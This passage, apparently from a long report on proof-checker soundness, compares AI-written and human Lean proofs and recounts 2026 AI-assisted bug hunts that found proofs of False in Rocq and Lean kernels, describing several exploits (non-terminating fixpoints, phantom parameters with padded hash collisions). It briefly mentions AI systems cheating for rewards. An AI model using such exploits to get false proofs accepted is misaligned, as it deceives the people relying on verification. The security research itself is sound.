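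Standard tactics make proof terms more uniform. `simp` and `rw`, which rewrite a goal, leave chains of the same few lemmas about equality. `omega` and `ring`, which handle routine arithmetic and algebra, add a certificate (a generated proof that their answer is right) to the term. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that such certificates make up 9% of the steps in Mathlib's proof terms. So a few programs generate part of what the kernel checks in human-written proofs.

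Mathlib contributors like to shorten proofs, which they call golfing, and the review guide allows it as long as the result stays readable. Golfing can decrease or increase the kernel's work, because replacing twenty lines with one powerful tactic may produce a much larger term. One very large term in Mathlib proves that the Cartan matrix of E8, an 8-by-8 matrix, has determinant 1. It has 561,653 nodes when Aryal counts it as a tree, because a tactic wrote out the same subproof many times. Pressure to make proofs faster mostly concerns the elaborator. For example, the guide tells authors to write `Type*` instead of `Type _`, because `Type _` gives Lean extra problems to solve and usually leads to the same term.

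The rule against extra axioms applies directly to what the kernel receives. Lean's reference manual lists three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any others appear when a user asks Lean to list a theorem's axioms. By January 2026, a daily job was also rechecking Mathlib with nanoda against a short list of permitted axioms. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, Hanson (2026) questioned one entry on the list but noted that the job would still catch any use of `native_decide`.

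`native_decide` is a tactic that settles a yes-or-no computation by running it as ordinary program code, so the proof is only as reliable as Lean's compiler. Mathlib does not allow it. Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed a linter, a program that warns about unwanted code, because the automated tests did not yet enforce the ban. At that time the kernel used the compiler to evaluate the computation while checking the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that the tactic now runs the computation and asserts the result as a new axiom. For years, then, Mathlib's proofs hardly tested the kernel's use of the compiler. The few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Ilunga described used `native_decide`, and its list of axioms includes the extra entry that would have kept it out of Mathlib.

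These rules govern what gets into Mathlib. The kernel has also checked human-written proofs that nobody reviewed to this standard, including abandoned drafts, students' exercises and research projects, but no record of them seems to have been kept.

### How repetitive human proofs are

*On the Naturalness of Proofs* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, 2018) measures how well simple language models predict the next token of a proof, where a token is a word or symbol. Its main measure is entropy, the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. An entropy of *H* bits is like a choice among 2^*H* equally likely tokens. English text has an entropy of 6 to 8 bits under such models, or 64 to 256 choices.

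The study used 9.8 million tokens of source text from 17 Coq projects and 108 million tokens of traces from the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant. The best model predicted each token from the few before it and from sequences that appeared earlier in the same file. Its average uncertainty was 2.28 bits per token on Coq and 1.28 on HOL Light, equivalent to choosing among about five and about two and a half equally likely tokens. Its top prediction was correct 70% of the time on Coq and 79% on HOL Light.

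The HOL Light figure is more interesting because those traces contain only primitive inferences and no tactics, so human proofs are evidently repetitive at the kernel's level too. Part of this repetition comes from the format, since the traces had lost their variable names and used only 1,837 different tokens. But a model that stored single tokens instead of sequences reached only 2.41 bits, so the arguments repeat as well as the vocabulary.

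This supports the earlier suspicion that a library provides far fewer independent tests than it has theorems, although one can't tell from the entropy how many. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to Lean. HOL Light's kernel applies a small set of fixed inference rules and has no counterpart to most of Lean's test for definitional equality, so two proofs that look alike in HOL Light's traces could still require different amounts of computation in Lean's kernel.

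### One theorem written three ways

A small theorem, adapted from Aryal, is handy for seeing what the elaborator keeps. If *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z* + 1:

```
theorem le_chain (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

`have` states an intermediate claim, *x* ≤ *z*, and proves it on the spot. A terser author would drop the claim and write one line:

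```
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

Leaving out the arguments that Lean fills in by itself, the two versions reach the kernel roughly as follows:

```
(fun hxz : x ≤ z => Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz) (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

In both cases the kernel infers that `Nat.le_trans hxy hyz` proves *x* ≤ *z* and compares this with what the next step requires. The first term has an extra function and an extra application, both of which are among the most common constructs in proof terms. A machine could state twenty unnecessary claims like `hxz`, all badly named, without adding any construct that the kernel doesn't routinely check.

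The third version replaces the whole proof with one word, `omega`. This tactic assumes *z* + 2 ≤ *x*, the negation of the goal, and translates it and the two hypotheses into statements about integers. Adding the three inequalities cancels *x*, *y* and *z* and leaves 2 ≤ 0, a contradiction. The certificate records all of this, which makes the term the most unusual of the three. The kernel has to check the translation into integers and some arithmetic on the coefficients, neither of which occurs in the first two versions.

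*Lean Refactor* (2026) gives two proofs of a competition problem about four natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first takes a few lines. It shows that *b* is at most 525, tries every value, and runs some of Lean's most computationally demanding tactics on hundreds of cases. The second takes more than 130 lines of explicit arithmetic, starting from the observation that (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) = 525. The first proof must give the kernel a far more complicated term, even though a reviewer who judged by length would call the second one bloated.

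### The size of machine proofs

Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, an average of about 820 lines a minute. The people who formalised the Kepler conjecture averaged 25,000 lines per work-year. At that rate, 13 million lines would take 520 work-years. Lines in different proof languages are not really comparable, but nobody could review code anywhere near as fast as the system wrote it.

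Some of this bulk is unnecessary. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a machine-written formalisation of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions. It ran to about 500,000 lines and was later shortened to about 200,000, according to Hales. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model trained to shorten Lean proofs. Its developers applied it to four solutions by another AI system, Seed-Prover, to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model shortened three of them by more than half and the fourth by 44%. Two of the shortened proofs also ran faster, by 25% and 81%, but a Lean proof's running time includes its tactics, so these figures do not show how much time was saved in the kernel.

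Search also leaves unnecessary steps in proofs, because a prover keeps any sequence that works. The *NanoProof* (2026) prover deletes redundant tactics from the proofs it finds, and in a typical training run this simplified 59% of those longer than one tactic. It saves the shortened proofs for further training, which may lead it to produce tidier proofs. Traditional automated provers also produce redundant steps. In *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026), minimisation cut the average proof of 1,431 equational problems from 6.6 steps to 4.5, and shortened those with at least 15 steps by 57%. These proofs work by replacing equals with equals, so the longer versions mainly give the kernel more steps of the same kind to check.

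Machine proofs are sometimes shorter than human ones. Aryal recalls that more than a third of the proofs from the first language-model prover for Lean, in 2021, were shorter than Mathlib's proofs of the same theorems and had smaller proof terms.

Size raises the overall risk, but it is poor evidence that the rate of false acceptances per declaration is higher.

### Style in whole libraries

Asher and Pellegrino compared three libraries that people review line by line (Mathlib and two others, on computer science and physics) with four that AI systems wrote with little or no such review. The largest AI-written library, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines. On five measures, every AI-written library fell outside the range of the three human-reviewed ones. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, shows what should remain of each difference after elaboration.

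| Measure | Human-written | AI-written | What reaches the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims stated inside a proof, per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | An extra function or local definition for each claim |
| Median proof length, in tokens | 10–17 | 22–49 | Unpredictable, since one token can stand for a large certificate |
| Declarations that are instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | Fewer such definitions for terms to refer to |
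| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | Only a different name |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | Nothing, as the kernel always gets every argument |

An instance is a declaration that registers a structure, such as the ring structure on the integers, so that Lean can apply general results about rings to them. A private declaration is one that other files cannot use. These two differences and the one in explicit arguments would annoy anyone building on the library, but give little reason to expect trouble in the kernel.

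The number of claims per theorem may also depend on a library's purpose. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, which exists to prove particular results, as the AI-written libraries do. The archive averages 0.89 claims per theorem, more than one of the AI-written libraries.

A less prominent measure, how often proofs explicitly unfold a definition, is more relevant to the kernel. Mathlib proofs do this about once per hundred theorems, and no area of Mathlib goes above four. In two of the AI-written libraries, the rates are 10 and 14 per hundred. Unfolding bypasses the lemmas that normally shield a proof from a definition's details, so it could well leave the kernel with more comparisons that need computation. The other two AI-written libraries are at Mathlib's level, so frequent unfolding isn't common to all machine authors.

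### What agents choose to change

Published libraries contain only the final result, but Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied individual steps of the work. They examined more than 6,000 commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, from nine public Lean projects with between 1 and 61 contributors. For each commit, they gave three AI agents the project as it stood just before the change and asked them to take the next step, without specifying what it was. The agents were Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro), Codex (GPT-5.2) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6). This let them compare each agent's change with the one a person had made. Their total of 4.7 million definitions counts a definition again at every commit and for each agent, so the number of distinct definitions is smaller.

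The agents mostly filled gaps marked with `sorry`. Definitions containing `sorry` accounted for 92% of Claude's modifications, 80% of Gemini's and 59% of Codex's, but only 19% of people's. The agents' modifications were also larger, with medians of 84 to 150 characters against 20 for people, and they rarely deleted anything. People removed 4,913 definitions, while no agent removed more than 618. The agents tended to work near a project's basic definitions or final theorems rather than in its densely connected middle.

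These are differences in what the agents chose to work on, which has little to do with the kernel. More relevant is a measure the study calls surprise. For a piece of text of *n* tokens, it is

*S* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(token | everything before it in the file),

where the probabilities come from a language model trained to write Lean proofs. People's edits left the surprise of a proof almost unchanged. The agents were drawn to proofs with high surprise, and their edits brought it down towards the average for the projects. The same preference for surprising proofs appeared when the researchers scored the text with two other models.

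Agents that were free to make the changes they chose made unusual proofs more ordinary. This is evidence against the idea that machine authors naturally tend toward strange proofs, at least when they imitate human work and have no difficult goal. The evidence is only about text, though. The researchers extracted definitions with a program that reads Lean files without compiling them, partly because the agents' changes often contained errors, so some of this text could never have reached a kernel.

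### Differences in the proof terms

Aryal compiled the proofs. The main machine corpus was a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's 2026 mathematics release. It contained about 36,000 theorems, all compiled against the same version of Mathlib.

A simple language model trained on Mathlib needed 5.15 bits per token for Mathlib source code it hadn't seen and 7.00 for OpenAI's code. Names, which don't affect how the kernel checks a proof, accounted for 76% of the gap.

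To compare terms that prove different theorems, Aryal reduced each step to a "gesture" by erasing names, keeping only the outermost symbol of each type, and recording how often the proof uses each hypothesis (never, once or more than once). For example, every step from *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* to *x* = *z* becomes the same gesture, whatever the three quantities are. Aryal then compared how often each of the 300 most common gestures occurred. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, OpenAI's projects were 280 bits from Mathlib. Random samples of Mathlib of the same size were typically 49 bits from the rest of Mathlib, so OpenAI's distance was 5.8 times that expected by chance.

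Tactics explain about a third of this difference. Certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's terms, compared with 9% in Mathlib's. Counting each certificate as a single step lowers the ratio to 3.7, and other ways of excluding tactic output give 3.4 and 3.9. The rest is in how the proofs themselves proceed, although some of it may reflect subject matter, which this comparison did not control for.

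For comparison, a second human corpus consists of two research projects written outside Mathlib to prove particular theorems. The table gives the share of theorems that show each of four patterns unusually strongly by Mathlib's standards. These four patterns contribute most to the difference between OpenAI's projects and Mathlib.

| Pattern | Mathlib | OpenAI | Human research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
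| Integer arithmetic inside chains of equations | 0.7% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Rewriting inside an expression that introduces a variable | 0.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Finishing by evaluating numbers | 0.6% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Normalising an expression, then finishing | 0.9% | 13.5% | 12.8% |

Only the first pattern is specific to the machine proofs, and it comes largely from calling `omega` in the middle of a calculation. The others also occur when people work towards a particular theorem without polishing their proofs for a library. The median theorem takes 27 steps in OpenAI's projects, 29 in the human research projects and 18.5 in Mathlib.

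Wasteful intermediate claims are a more distinctive trait of machine proofs. Of OpenAI's proofs, 40% would be smaller without their intermediate claims, against 26% in the research projects and 13% in Mathlib. As `le_chain` shows, such claims should be harmless to the kernel. They even make machine proofs more predictable. For a model trained on Mathlib's proof terms, OpenAI's terms and Mathlib's were equally easy to predict, at 3.27 bits per step. A small difference appeared only after Aryal excluded the proofs with wasteful claims.

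Math Inc.'s sphere-packing formalisation suggests that clumsy source code need not produce unusual proof terms. Half of its proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, a higher share than in OpenAI's proofs. Yet its mix of steps is only 1.4 times as far from Mathlib's as chance would produce, and is closer to human code than that of any other machine corpus in the study. A fifth of its theorems no longer compiled with the version of Lean that Aryal used, so the comparison covers only the remaining theorems, which tend to have shorter proofs.

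Asher and Pellegrino likewise found that statistics of elaborated terms did not distinguish machine-written libraries from human-written ones. In Mathlib, each token of proof source produces about 22 nodes of proof term on average. This average ranges from 11 to 98 across Mathlib's areas, and the four AI-written libraries fall within that range, at 11 to 27.

### From style to risk

These measurements allow a rough estimate in place of an invented one. OpenAI's proofs call arithmetic and similar automation 21% of the time, and Mathlib's 4% of the time. Aryal measured about 143,000 Mathlib proofs, so around 5,700 of them are clean tests of how the kernel handles certificates. With the earlier rule for classes of input, the 95% limit for OpenAI's proofs is

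3 × 0.21 / 5,700, or about 1 in 9,000.

The same Mathlib proofs give a limit of about 1 in 48,000 for further proofs of the same kind, so the shift towards automation raises the limit about fivefold. The caveats about independence and unnoticed failures still apply, and machine-written proofs may also use `omega` on harder problems than human-written ones do. Still, this increase is much smaller than the thousandfold one assumed earlier for illustration. If kernel bugs were spread over the common kinds of proof step, Mathlib's record would be decent evidence about OpenAI's proofs.

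Long use should already have exposed bugs in the common steps, but a comparison of the 300 most common gestures leaves out the rare ones. Gestures also discard details that the kernel's code may depend on. For example, a proof about 2 + 2 can have the same gestures as one about numbers with ten thousand digits. Aryal's gestures describe the proofs of theorems, whereas the July 2026 bug concerned the declaration of an inductive type. Asher and Pellegrino leave out metaprograms, which can bypass the elaborator. Both studies also examine finished, published work. If a search makes a million attempts and keeps one, the corpus doesn't include the other 999,999 or show how strange they became before something worked.

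The best evidence is on language models trained on human Lean code. Their source text is recognisably different from human text, but their proof terms mostly combine the same steps found in human proofs, in different proportions. For systems that search extensively for any proof the kernel accepts, studies have measured wasted steps but apparently have not compared the proof terms with human ones.

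Code coverage would be a more direct test. Programmers measure it by adding counters to a program that record which lines and branches run on a given input. Someone could build Lean's kernel with such counters, replay Mathlib and a large machine-written project through it, and list the branches that only the machine proofs reach. The counters would also need to log the largest numbers and deepest nestings, which line counts miss. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, though exported proofs would make it fairly easy to run for all but the largest projects.

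## Soundness bugs found before and during the AI bug hunts

Comparing proof terms shows which inputs are rare in human work, but the bugs people have found are better evidence of whether a checker goes wrong on them. Rocq's developers keep a public list of its bugs, and Isabelle has a few well-known cases. In 2026 several people used AI models to try to break checkers that mathematicians had trusted for years. Much besides the inputs changed, so comparing the bugs found before and after is not a clean natural experiment on human and machine inputs.

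### Rocq's critical bugs

Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, a file in the proof assistant's source repository, lists the critical bugs found since version 8.0 (2004). As of version 8.20 (2024), it has 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones, or about 2.7 a year. This is higher than the usual figure, an average of one a year, which Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues gave in 2020 while building a verified checker for Coq. The difference probably comes partly from what counts as a critical bug. The list includes library axioms that clash with the logic, gaps in `coqchk` (Coq's stand-alone checker for compiled files) and a command that fails to report unsafe settings, none of which is quite a case of the kernel accepting a bad proof.

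Most of the entries don't show whether people met these bugs in ordinary work or went looking for them, because 48 of the 55 give little more than the finders' names. One bug plainly came from deliberate effort, with several developers adding tricks until they had exploits for a whole series of versions. In six cases, something had gone wrong first. Enrico Tassi found a bug by running `coqchk` on the Mathematical Components library, a large human-written development. Pierre-Marie Pédrot found one while investigating why Coq unexpectedly refused to treat certain terms as equal. In the other four, a developer started from an issue already on file and found that it led to a more serious problem.

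Often somebody notices a symptom by accident, and an expert then hunts for the contradiction behind it. The Coq developers Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond appear as finders in 36 of the 55 entries, so people who knew the code found, or at least diagnosed, most of the bugs. Outsiders also hunted for bugs long before AI models did. Georgi Guninski, a security researcher known for finding vulnerabilities in web browsers, found a bug that the developers fixed in 2010.

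Most entries also rate the risk of someone triggering the bug by accident. The ratings are informal, ranging from "unrealistic to be exploited by chance" to "systematic", so sorting them takes some judgement.

| Risk according to the list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Unlikely by accident, or needs a plugin, a crafted file or some other unusual input | 21 |
| Possible in ordinary use, at least for people who use the feature concerned | 20 |
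| No rating | 14 |

The near-even split counts somewhat against the idea that kernel bugs need input very unlike what a person would write. It counts less because 9 of the 20 bugs in the middle row concern built-in integers, floating-point numbers and arrays, which most mathematicians rarely need in a proof. But many Coq users verify software and do use these features.

A bug rated as high risk can also go unnoticed for years. Coq's native conversion machine, which tests definitional equality by compiling terms to machine code, compared the wrong components of function types. The list rates the risk as systematic, yet the bug was in every release from 8.5 to 8.16.0, nearly seven years. A fault that occurs on every relevant input can evidently stay hidden if few people use such inputs, or if the wrong comparison seldom makes a false statement provable.

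Repairs didn't always fix the whole problem either. In May 2006 Coq gained template polymorphism, which lets a single definition, such as that of lists, work for both small and large types. That change led to four critical bugs, which developers fixed in October 2011, January 2014, August 2019 and November 2019. The last two bugs both involved missing constraints in template polymorphism, but the August fix did not resolve the November bug. Reliability formulas that count repairs as improvements treat each fault as separate, which is optimistic in a case like this.

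Tassi's bug, which is on the list, comes close to a kind of case Paulson said he did not know of, in which an independent checker catches a soundness error that a kernel missed. Coq was leaving certain constraints out of its compiled files, and `coqchk` exposed this in 2014. But `coqchk` shares much of its code with Coq's kernel, so Paulson could fairly say that it is hardly independent. For 27 of the 55 bugs, the list records no affected version of `coqchk`, mostly because `coqchk` leaves out the fast evaluation machinery that contained the fault.

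### Two Isabelle cases

Isabelle protects against false theorems differently, by making theorems an abstract type. Paulson explains that this approach goes back to Robin Milner, who designed the programming language ML to support it. The rest of the program can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel's inference rules, so there doesn't need to be a proof term that an attacker could forge. An attacker might still exploit definitions and evaluation tools.

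Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described the best-known case in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015). Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later, with separate definitions for different types. It checked that these definitions were not circular, but it followed the dependencies only through constants and not through types. The contradiction needs three steps:

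1. Declare a truth value *c* without defining it yet.
2. Define a type *T* whose elements are *True* and *c*.
3. Define *c* to mean "the elements of *T* are not all equal".

If *c* is true, *T* has only one element, so its elements are all equal and *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* has two different elements, so *c* is true. Later versions of Isabelle also track dependencies through types.

Kunčar and Popescu were working out exactly which combinations of definitions are safe. It is hard to imagine anyone writing those three lines while trying to prove a theorem, and people using the checker honestly will never reveal this sort of bug, however long they use it. But a program that generated definitions at random and kept the useful ones might write them.

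Paulson surveyed soundness bugs in Isabelle and other systems in January 2026. A 2025 case involved normalisation by evaluation, a tool that simplifies an expression by translating it into a program and running it. This is much faster than applying inference rules one at a time, but the user has to trust far more code. In both cases, the bug was in the machinery around the basic inference rules, not in the rules themselves, which decades of proofs had exercised constantly.

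### Stérin's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Anthropic's model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq development. The development concerns BB(4), which measures how long a four-state Turing machine can run before halting. The model's proofs were shorter than the originals 70% of the time. Because people had already proved all 260 lemmas, none of the model's proofs could have stood out as proving a false statement.

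In March, Tristan Stérin gave the same model the opposite job of finding proofs of `False`, with hints from experts about where to look. The model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are other checkers for Lean. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself, aiming to prove it correct.

Security advisories describe some of the Rocq bugs. Two that credit Stérin concern the guard checker, the part of Rocq that makes sure every recursive definition terminates. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint* explains that one of these bugs let through a definition of a number equal to its own successor, from which any statement can be proved. The proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and Rocq's command for listing assumptions does not reveal the problem.

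That bug entered the code with Coq 8.20, so it was about a year and a half old when Stérin ran the experiment. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint* lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected, so the bug it describes may be much older. The lack of a lower limit could also mean that nobody traced the bug's origin. Users had therefore not had the same chance to find all seven bugs, and a fair test of which bugs survive long use would have to account for each bug's age.

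Rocq 9.2.0 fixed both of these bugs, but it still has at least two others that allow a proof of `False`. VulnCheck's *rocq prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close* credits one to Gilbert, and that bug requires a user to switch off a safety check inside a module. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* credits the other to Yann Leray, and that bug again concerns the guard checker.

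Seven soundness bugs in one experiment is far above the historical rate. If bugs were found at random at an average of one a year, the chance of finding seven or more in a given year would be about 1 in 12,000. At the 2.7 a year that the Coq list implies, it would be about 2%. Stérin needed much less than a year. These comparisons assume that each proof of `False` came from a different bug, but one bug can allow several such proofs.

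### Lean from July to September 2026

Lean's kernel had been in heavy use for years when the hunts reached it. Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013. By June 2026, it had more than 250,000 installations, and over 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on it (Lean 2026).

Patrick Hulin found the first bug of the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on July 22 fixed it. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` on July 28 and reported the bug. De Moura writes that a fix followed within an hour.

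Shortly before, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug that Kumar's file also exploited. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's public report. If the model had borrowed from it, the case would be weaker evidence of what models can find unaided. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that the discoveries came close together because models able to find such bugs had just become available.

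Daniel Selsam's hunt at OpenAI came next and had led to six fixes by August 1. The August 10 release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) class three of the six as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue and two as not known to affect soundness. Only one of the three soundness bugs could get a false proof past Comparator when Comparator ran without a second kernel.

De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt itself, on August 24. On September 9 Ilunga reported the string-slicing fault, which had come up during testing of GPT-5.6 on code review. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it does not belong in the count because it was not a kernel bug.

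The September 14 release fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. According to Lean (2026), two were in the kernel and one was in how Lean's runtime tracks memory. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from one of the kernel bugs, and nanoda caught both. Both the kernel and nanoda accepted a single bogus proof that exploited the other kernel bug. De Moura's August statement that nanoda caught everything Selsam found therefore no longer held.

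| Date public | Found by | Soundness bugs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | A malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel |
| July 25–28 | Kumar, with AI assistance | 1 | A metaprogram that sends a declaration straight to the kernel |
| August 1–10 | Selsam, with a cybersecurity AI | 3, and 1 possible | Metaprogramming; nanoda caught them all |
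| September 14 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | 3 | Deliberately constructed input; one needs at least 18 GB of free memory |

That makes eight confirmed soundness bugs in under eight weeks, including the one in the runtime. None of them can be triggered from ordinary source text, whereas one of Stérin's bugs in Rocq needed only a recursive definition. A prover that tries many recursive definitions in Rocq and keeps those the guard checker accepts could conceivably run into such a bug by accident, but in Lean it would first have to write metaprograms.

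The finds alone do not show how many bugs remain. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the fish in a pond by netting it twice with equal effort and not returning the catch. Suppose each netting catches the same fraction *p* of the fish present. With *N* fish at the outset, the first catch is *c*₁ = *pN* and the second is *c*₂ = *p*(*N* − *c*₁). Solving for *N* gives

*N* = *c*₁² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

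If two catches from a pond yield 20 and then 10 fish, the formula estimates 40 fish in all, with 10 remaining. Selsam's two batches contained 3 bugs each, for which the formula has no finite answer. Adding the one possible bug to the first batch gives an estimate of 16 bugs, with 9 remaining. Neither result is reliable, because the effort was surely unequal, the models may have been different, and Lean's developers added several defensive checks between the batches that may have blocked other bugs. Still, finding as many bugs in the second batch as in the first does not suggest that few remained.

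Fewer soundness bugs seem to have turned up since. De Moura's mid-October account of Lean's new defences refers to the two August postmortems and mentions no later kernel bug. That could mean the repairs worked, or that people were hunting less.

### What the hunts changed besides the inputs

Even if a bug hunt raised the number of soundness bugs found per year a hundredfold, we would learn little about how often an honest prover encounters one.

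People who set out to break a checker succeed fairly often. Kunčar and Popescu found their contradiction by thinking about definitions, and Coq's developers turned reported issues into exploits without a language model. Comparing a century's worth of mathematicians' work-hours spent proving theorems with a few weeks of an AI system attacking the kernel therefore confounds the change of author with the change of task. Neither the Lean nor the Rocq hunt included the matching control, a group of human experts hunting for as long as the model did, with the same hints.

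Effort is just as hard to separate. Calculating a rate from "three bugs" requires the number of attempts, which Lean's release notes don't give. After the Collatz case became news in late July, more people also had reason to look at Lean's kernel, and the Lean FRO was recruiting experts to find more bugs. Some of the August and September finds might have happened in any year with that much interest.

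Access to the source code probably makes the biggest difference to what finding a bug implies. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a false acceptance requires three unusual things in the same declaration, each of which appears independently in one in a thousand honest machine proofs. One honest proof in a billion would have all three, so a prover that makes ten million attempts would have about a 1% chance of hitting the bug. An agent that can read the kernel's code sees that a check is missing, works out which three things are needed and combines them on purpose, so its first well-aimed attempt may succeed. Most exploits need several conditions at once, and the September memory bug is an extreme case because it requires forcing a 32-bit counter to overflow.

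The unusual constructions an exploit needs may not occur independently. If a proof that uses one is more likely to use the others, the rate of accidental triggers could be far higher than one in a billion. An exploit's complexity is therefore a reason to expect accidents to be rare, but it isn't enough to estimate how rare.

Stérin's experiment found seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but the comparison is flawed because the experts' hints for Rocq were better than those for Lean. Within six months, other people had found eight soundness bugs in Lean. Unless all eight entered the code after March, which is hard to believe, the experiment missed some of them. The result of a hunt depends heavily on who is hunting and how much help they have, so a failed hunt is weak evidence that a kernel is sound. For much the same reason, a successful hunt is weak evidence of danger in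 ordinary work.

The hunts showed that bugs in a proof checker can survive years of human use. Xena rejects both the view that a Lean check settles everything and the view that, after the Lean bug and with AI systems liable to cheat for rewards, it "doesn't tell us much at all". There is also good reason to think that the surviving bugs in Lean had not damaged its human-written library. Lean now ships with con-leche, a kernel whose developers have proved in Lean that everything it accepts is consistent if set theory is consistent. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

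This partly answers the earlier worry that false acceptances in Mathlib might have gone unnoticed, since con-leche checks every term, however plausible the lemma. Mathlib in its current form therefore seems to contain no contradiction that the eight bugs let in, barring faults in the compiler or runtime underneath con-leche. The human record was clean even though the kernel was unsound, which is what one would expect from the argument about untested paths, at least for the library's own style of proof.

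It doesn't follow that machine provers stray from those paths by accident. Software that isn't designed to attack the kernel does sometimes send it invalid proofs. The notes for version 4.33.0 record a fault in `grind`, one of Lean's automated tactics, that in one case produced a proof the kernel rejected, and the notes for 4.34.0 record a similar fault in `grind` and a related tactic, `lia`. The kernel worked as intended in these cases. They are a better model of accidental errors by provers than anything in the bug hunts, because the errors came from ordinary attempts to prove ordinary statements.

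The old bugs could now be used to test this. Lean 4.32.0 came out before any of the summer's fixes, so it probably contains most or all of the eight bugs. Researchers could run ordinary provers against that version, told only to prove theorems, and recheck every accepted proof with the repaired kernel and con-leche. If only the old kernel accepts a proof, and ordinary differences between versions don't explain why, the proof may have exploited a bug by accident. If 30,000 varied proofs from one prover produced no such case, the three-over-*n* rule would put that prover's rate below about 1 in 10,000. Researchers could start with existing proofs, since around 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code.

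## Kernel features that human proofs seldom exercise

A kernel must accept valid declarations and reject invalid ones, but Mathlib tests only the first. As far as anyone knows, every declaration in Mathlib is valid, so a program that accepted every file it could read would also pass. Ordinary use rarely tests rejection either, because the elaborator stops nearly all invalid declarations before they reach the kernel.

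Some parts of a kernel, such as arithmetic on numbers with millions of digits, get little use. But most of the Lean bugs from the summer of 2026 were in features that human proofs use all the time. Those features had hardly ever received malformed input. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs proof checkers on a shared set of test files, now supplies such input in 97 invalid proofs. Lean 4.35.0 rejected all of them in late November 2026.

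Lean's developers have fixed all the Lean bugs described here. A number such as #14576 identifies a bug report or a fix in Lean's public repository.

### Nested inductive types

An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To check a nested type, Lean's kernel replaces the inner use (here, "list of trees") with an auxiliary type and then checks the simpler types that result.

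Bug #14576 concerned information that gets lost in this replacement. These two declarations are valid and harmless:

```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Labelled α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled Tree 7 → Tree
```

`Labelled` has a number `n` in its type, but the data it stores doesn't depend on `n`. De Moura calls such a parameter "phantom". When the kernel processes `Tree`, it replaces `Labelled Tree 7` with an auxiliary type that stores a `Tree`, and the 7 disappears. The kernel used to check only the auxiliary type, so someone could put a meaningless expression in place of the 7 and the kernel would accept the declaration.

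The elaborator does check the 7, so nobody can do this from ordinary source code. People could have declared thousands of types like `Tree` without noticing a problem, because the kernel's result was correct for each of them.

A kernel that accepts a meaningless argument has made a false acceptance, but turning that into a proof of a false statement takes more work. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* explains that the published exploit padded two expressions until their hashes matched. A hash is a short number computed from an expression, which lets the kernel compare expressions quickly. VulnCheck treats the matching hashes as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause. But such a match is unlikely to happen by accident. If a hash has 32 bits, two given expressions will match by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. A metaprogram with an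 unintentional bug might well have got a bad argument past the kernel, but that probably would not have led to a proof of a false statement.

Lean's developers also fixed a related bug, #14616. The kernel gives its auxiliary types names containing `_nested`, which could clash with a declaration that already used one. Again, hardly anyone would use such a name by accident. Nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust, caught the problem.

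### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

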